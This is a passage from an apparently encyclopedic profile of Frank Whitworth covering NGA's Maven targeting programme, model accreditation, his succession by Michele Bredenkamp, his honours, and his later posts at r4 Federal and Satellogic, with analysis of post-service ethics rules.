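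He also made large claims about speed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 2,000 people worked in the cell that handled urgent targets. Whitworth said a team of 20 at Fort Bragg, from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, had recently used Maven to match or exceed that cell's performance. He did not say how anyone had measured this. He had some experience to judge by. He told the Council he had been in charge of "relocatable targeting" for Central Command in that war, and called it one of the hardest things he had ever done. His official biography doesn't list a job under that name.

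In the same keynote, he said Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which doesn't leave much time to question what the software has found.

Whitworth has used the figure of 80 percent for two different measures. In his House testimony, he credited Maven with cutting the time for targeting work "by as much as 80 percent". In the keynote, he said that the models' latency, the delay while they process an image, had improved by 80 percent, and that targeting work had sped up by "a substantial amount". These statements could both be true, but an 80 percent cut in processing time would shorten the whole job by 80 percent only if processing had taken up nearly all of the time.

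In a *Project Announcement* dated 9 September 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general said that it and NGA's inspector general would jointly evaluate how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the military. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's inspector general had started the project on its own initiative (*Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*).

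The result is secret. The inspectors issued their report on 10 February 2026, about three months after Whitworth left, according to Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026) lists one recommendation, still open and not marked as significant. In June 2026 the office began checking on it, along with open recommendations from four other reports. The inspectors may have found little wrong, or the single recommendation may be broad. NGA's own inspector general included AI and innovation among the agency's main challenge areas in NGA OIG's *Fall FY25 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

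### Computing power and labelled data

In August 2024 Whitworth said NGA's computing power was "still stuck in kind of 2016, 2017". The agency was building more models and producing more detections each day on the same equipment, which was starting to slow down a programme whose main selling point was speed.

The following spring, Whitworth was still seeking more funding for computing and was "confident" of getting it, Albon (2025) reported in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*. By May he was citing figures from Amazon, whose cloud NGA used, that ranked the agency as the largest user of Nvidia's H100 chips in Amazon's classified data centres. He also announced a $25 million contract with the University of Illinois for high-performance computing. He still expected more problems, because the number of satellites was growing and each new model would have to process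 their images.

NGA was also short of staff time. A computer vision model learns from images in which a person has marked and named the objects in a form the software can use, a process called data labelling. NGA's analysts already record what they see in a standard written format, and labelling is extra work. Whitworth told the Council it would be unfair to ask them to spend 15 percent of their time on it, since they would reasonably ask which of their warning duties to drop.

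NGA decided to pay contractors to do the labelling instead. In August 2024, Whitworth announced that the agency would seek bids the next month for a labelling contract with a ceiling of more than $700 million. He described it as the largest such request the US government had made. He hoped labelling would one day become part of an analyst's ordinary work, but he would not predict when.

Someone once asked Whitworth whether NGA should encourage early retirement for staff who were uncomfortable with AI. He said that was "about the fastest meeting I've ever had." He thought people with 20 to 40 years of experience were best able to teach the models.

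### What he wanted from machines, and what he left to people

Whitworth wanted software to search more images than people could, to work while they slept, and to help with prediction. NGA was testing models that combined images with text, and he thought these could make identifications faster and more complete. In his House testimony, he described pilot projects in which generative AI sifted through millions of detections and reports, freeing analysts for work that needs "deeper analytical insight".

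Whitworth told the Council that Maven was an aid to decision-making and "not a decision-maker". People decided whether to strike, and a commander remained accountable for the result. At the same event, he raised the question of autonomy himself and said he did not know whether the work would eventually become autonomous. He thought autonomy was not an American way of war for offensive operations but was probably acceptable for defensive ones, and he deferred to his superiors.

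He also wanted experienced analysts to keep checking the models. He told reporters that although some people expected models to train themselves, clever adversaries would try to corrupt the training data, and he trusted a veteran to notice. He compared a model to an "entry level analyst" whom people teach and correct. The comparison is useful but limited, because a widely used model, unlike a new analyst, can repeat the same mistake at every command that runs it.

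Whitworth thought a model should earn trust by passing tests that others could understand. On 30 August 2024 he announced a pilot scheme for the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM, which he pronounced "A game". It had four levels, and he later explained them to the Council:

- Level one covers the model's documentation, how its developers trained it and whether they are certified.
- Level two adds scrutiny of the training data.
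- Level three compares the model's outputs with its inputs.
- Level four would be stricter still, and he did not expect to reach it for some time.

People who write or use the code take a separate course on responsible AI, which covers the laws of armed conflict and ends with a pledge.

When a reporter asked who would do the scoring, Whitworth said NGA would set the standards and work out such details during the pilot. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used in Maven and the other developed by an unnamed intelligence partner. He did not say which level either had reached. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be quick and repeatable, but two was a small number for an agency that had described its growth in models as significant.

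Whitworth gave much stronger public evidence of the models' speed than of their accuracy. In the May 2025 keynote he said nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from noncombatants. He then said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and gave the latency figure, but he published no rate for missed objects or false detections. There may be good reasons to keep these rates secret, since an adversary could use them to learn what the models miss.

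## Departure from the agency and work in industry

On 5 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that President Trump had nominated Army Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp as the next director of NGA. She was one of 17 officers in the Department of War's *General and Flag Officers Announcement for Sept. 5, 2025* (2025). Another was Heidi Berg, who had followed Whitworth at Africa Command in 2018 and was now nominated for a third star.

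Bredenkamp had followed a similar career path to Whitworth's. According to NGA's *Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp*, she had commanded a targeting squadron at JSOC and served as vice director of the Joint Staff's J-2. Vincent, in *Trump selects top military intel advisor to run the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency*, reported that she had been the DNI's adviser on military affairs since January 2024. Whitworth had taken over NGA in June 2022. Vincent wrote that he had led it since "early 2022", which was when the Senate confirmed him.

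The Senate confirmed Bredenkamp on 19 September. The Congressional Record lists her as one of five Army officers appointed as lieutenant generals under section 601. Like Whitworth in 2022, she already held the rank.

Michele Bredenkamp became director on 5 November 2025 in a ceremony at NGA's headquarters in Springfield, Virginia. A lapse in funding had closed much of the federal government since 1 October, and SpaceNews' *New NGA head makes industry debut at GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) described her as taking the job "with little fanfare". ODNI published its account, *Intelligence Community, Department of War Welcome LTG Michele Bredenkamp as Director* (2025), five days after the ceremony.

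Aaron Lukas, the principal deputy DNI, and Bradley Hansell, the under secretary of war for intelligence and security, welcomed Bredenkamp, representing the director's two chains of authority. Whitworth told her she was inheriting "an agency at the height of its capabilities" but with "so much more to do", and he thanked her for her friendship. Hansell called her "a battle-tested leader" and said that he, the President and the Secretary of War had full confidence in her. Lukas expected her to use AI and data analytics. The published excerpts from both officials are about Bredenkamp, and ODNI praised Whitworth in a separate passage about an award.

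### How his term compares

None of the official announcements explains the change or its timing. NGA's list of past directors shows whether his term was unusually short. The months below are approximate because the list doesn't include exact days.

| Director | Term | Months | Status in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Dantone | October 1996 – March 1998 | 17 | Serving officer |
| James King | March 1998 – September 2001 | 42 | Serving officer |
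| James Clapper | September 2001 – July 2006 | 58 | Retired officer |
| Robert Murrett | July 2006 – August 2010 | 49 | Serving officer |
| Letitia Long | August 2010 – October 2014 | 50 | Civilian |
| Robert Cardillo | October 2014 – February 2019 | 52 | Civilian |
| Robert Sharp | February 2019 – June 2022 | 40 | Serving officer |
| Frank Whitworth | June 2022 – November 2025 | 41 | Serving officer |

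Whitworth stayed a month longer than Sharp and eight to eleven months less than Murrett, Long and Cardillo. However, the three directors who were not on active duty had the three longest terms, and Whitworth's was the third longest among the five serving officers. The timing of his departure was therefore ordinary, though term lengths don't show who chose the date or whether he would have liked to stay.

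The list also shows why Whitworth is counted as the eighth director of an agency that has had its present name only since November 2003. The count includes Dantone and King, who led only the agency's forerunner, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. SpaceNews called Bredenkamp the ninth director since 2003, but counting from that year she would be the seventh.

### Honours and years of service

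Whitworth received the George Washington Spymaster Award, which ODNI calls the DNI's highest honour. The name refers to Washington's use of spies during the Revolutionary War. ODNI cited his leadership "across thirty years of public service", whereas BENS credits him with more than 36 years of commissioned service.

The larger figure is better because it fits a commission in 1989, and public service can't be shorter than the commissioned service it includes. "Thirty" is probably a round number. The same release credits Bredenkamp with "more than 30 years".

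The U.S. Navy biography lists these military decorations:

- Three Defense Superior Service Medals and four Defense Meritorious Service Medals. The Defense Department gives both for work in joint organisations, and the first is the higher award, for posts of significant responsibility.
- One Legion of Merit, for exceptionally meritorious service.
- Four Bronze Stars. This medal can be for heroism or for meritorious service in a conflict, and the Navy doesn't specify which applied to him.

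He also holds several awards from within the intelligence profession. The Knowlton Award recognises contributions to Army intelligence and is named after Thomas Knowlton, who led a scouting unit for Washington in 1776. It is a less obvious award for a naval officer, and Whitworth may have received it because of his years at Fort Bragg. He also holds the Defense Intelligence Agency Director's Award and two leadership awards named after the naval intelligence officers Edwin Layton, who served the Pacific Fleet at the time of Pearl Harbor and Midway, and Rufus Taylor, who later became deputy director of central intelligence.

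The list of decorations may be incomplete. The Navy's page does not include the Spymaster Award or his last two posts, so the list may not have been updated with any medals from those posts.

Whitworth also won the Wash100 Award four years in a row. Executive Mosaic, a company that serves government contractors, gives this trade award to both executives and officials. According to Wash100 (2026), the shutdown prevented him from collecting the 2025 award that autumn, so he accepted it on 22 April 2026, by which time he was an executive.

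### r4 Federal and other civilian posts

Whitworth's first reported job in industry was at r4 Federal, the defence subsidiary of r4 Technologies, an AI company in Ridgefield, Connecticut. The founders of the travel website Priceline created the parent company in 2013, according to r4 Technologies' *r4 Federal Awarded Contract Under Missile Defense Agency's SHIELD IDIQ Program* (2025).

Whitworth joined r4 Federal as president of national security, according to a paid announcement from the company and HSToday's *Retired Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth Named President of National Security at r4 Federal*. Neither source is dated, but he held the job by March 2026. On 22 April he became chief executive of the subsidiary. BENS still lists his earlier title, as "President for National Security".

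The company's main product combines data from separate systems so that managers can see it in one place when making decisions. Some of those systems are "digital twins", software models of real equipment or operations that users update with new data. r4 Federal had worked mostly on sustainment, or keeping forces supplied and their equipment in repair. GovConWire's *Frank Whitworth Appointed r4 Federal CEO* reported that Whitworth was to extend the products to operational decisions and the intelligence community.

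Whitworth took over r4 Federal, which another retired flag officer, Rear Admiral Mark Heinrich, had built up. Heinrich moved to a new public-sector division, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Former NGA Director Frank Whitworth Named Chief Executive Officer of r4 Federal*. In December 2025 r4 Federal had won a place on a Missile Defense Agency contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the company's income, because a place on the contract only allows it to compete for orders.

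When he joined r4 Federal, Whitworth said that AI, data and cloud computing together offered "a rare opportunity to improve how we anticipate threats". He also spoke of faster decisions and "our mandate for rapid modernization". He had made similar points about prediction and speed at NGA, but much more specifically. As director he had discussed how to test models and what to leave to people, and he did not address either topic in his statements for r4 Federal and Satellogic.

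According to BENS, he is also a distinguished senior fellow there and the founder and chief executive of Whitworth Strategies, LLC. BENS doesn't describe its services or clients, but the firm's name suggests a consultancy.

### Satellogic

On 25 March 2026, Satellogic (2026) announced that Whitworth had become a strategic adviser. He was to advise on customers around the world, the company's product and technology plans, and how intelligence agencies could use frequent satellite images. ExecutiveBiz noted at the time that he was still at r4 Federal, so he worked with both companies for several months.

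Whitworth became Satellogic's president on 8 September. He runs internal operations, connects the company's work for customers with its sales and marketing, and shapes strategy for its defence and intelligence products. He reports to Emiliano Kargieman, the chief executive and co-founder. Satellogic described the r4 Federal post as his "most recent role", which suggests that he had left it after less than five months as chief executive.

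Joey Roulette of Reuters reported that Satellogic had 18 imaging satellites and sold data to governments and companies. It also sells whole satellite networks to countries. Its next project is Merlin, a group of satellites that would photograph the entire planet every day. The company planned to launch the first of eight initial Merlin satellites in October 2026. It expects Merlin to be especially useful at sea, where fewer satellites take images. The company will combine the images with the position signals that ships broadcast, which could help analysts notice a ship that has switched off its signal.

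Whitworth's argument for such a system follows from his earlier work on warning, because analysts need many images to establish what is normal at a port or airfield. In March he cited "the resulting imperative for persistent monitoring", and in September he called the company's version of it "no longer a future concept". But one picture a day is not fully persistent, since a missile launcher can leave its shelter and return between two passes, and cloud can spoil an ordinary photograph.

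### Rules on working for contractors

Federal law allows a retired admiral to work for a defence contractor. Most of the limits are on contacting the government for that contractor.

| Law | What a former officer may not do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Section 207 of title 18 | Try to influence officials, on someone else's behalf, over a specific contract or case in which he took a personal and substantial part | Permanent |
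| Section 207 of title 18 | Do the same over a specific matter that was pending under his responsibility in his last year of service | Two years |
| Section 207 of title 18, for flag officers and other senior officials | Seek official action for someone else from the part of government where he served in his last year | One year |
| Section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, for three- and four-star officers | Lobby senior officials on Defense Department matters | Two years |
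| Section 2104 of title 41 | Take pay from a contractor after holding certain procurement roles, or personally making certain decisions, on its contracts above $10 million | One year |

Section 207 generally leaves a former officer free to help a company behind the scenes. The lobbying rule is stricter because it also covers research and planning that he does to support a lobbying contact. Some senior officials who worked on large acquisitions must ask a Pentagon ethics lawyer for a written opinion before accepting pay from a contractor within two years of leaving. A retired career officer needs government approval to work for a foreign government, but usually not to work for a company that sells to one.

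Satellogic dates Whitworth's retirement only to "late 2025". The one-year limit on contacts would therefore end around the end of 2026, and the lobbying limit about a year later. Both limits applied when he became president, but he could still run the company's operations, plan its products and deal with foreign customers. Satellogic did not explain in either announcement how he would comply with the limits when selling to the US government.

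Such moves are common. Cardillo is now at Planet Federal, part of another satellite imagery company, according to SatNews' *Silicon Valley Space Week Speaker Focus* (2026). John Hyten, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, became chairman of a satellite maker's advisory board in March 2026 (Astranis, 2026), more than four years after he left office.

The Next Web's *Satellogic hires the former head of US spy-satellite intelligence as president* (2026) objected that Whitworth, who had set requirements for what US satellites collect, was now responsible for selling images to his successor. It also said that the arrangement was legal and that he was "not an unusual case".

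The National Reconnaissance Office buys commercial images on NGA's behalf, so the article is imprecise in placing Whitworth on "the buying side" of the market. The objection still holds, because NGA's needs shape those purchases. Whitworth also began advising Satellogic less than five months after leaving NGA, although the article refers to a ten-month gap between the two jobs.

The article's more serious point is that Whitworth has knowledge a small company may lack, even if its images are good. He knows how an agency writes a requirement, what proof of performance it accepts and which budget could fund a purchase. Rules about contacts do little to stop him from using this knowledge inside the company, provided that he protects classified and other restricted information.

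The article includes no reply from Whitworth or Satellogic. The closest is Kargieman's statement that Whitworth's understanding of defence requirements and customers' problems made him "uniquely suited to help us scale". By this reasoning, the government benefits too, because suppliers waste less effort on products it can't use. Brian Monheiser of Larx, a data company, described that problem to SpaceNews, saying that industry needed NGA to explain why the products companies were building "either are or aren't a fit". But Monheiser wanted the agency to explain this to suppliers in general, while hiring a former director gives one supplier an advantage.
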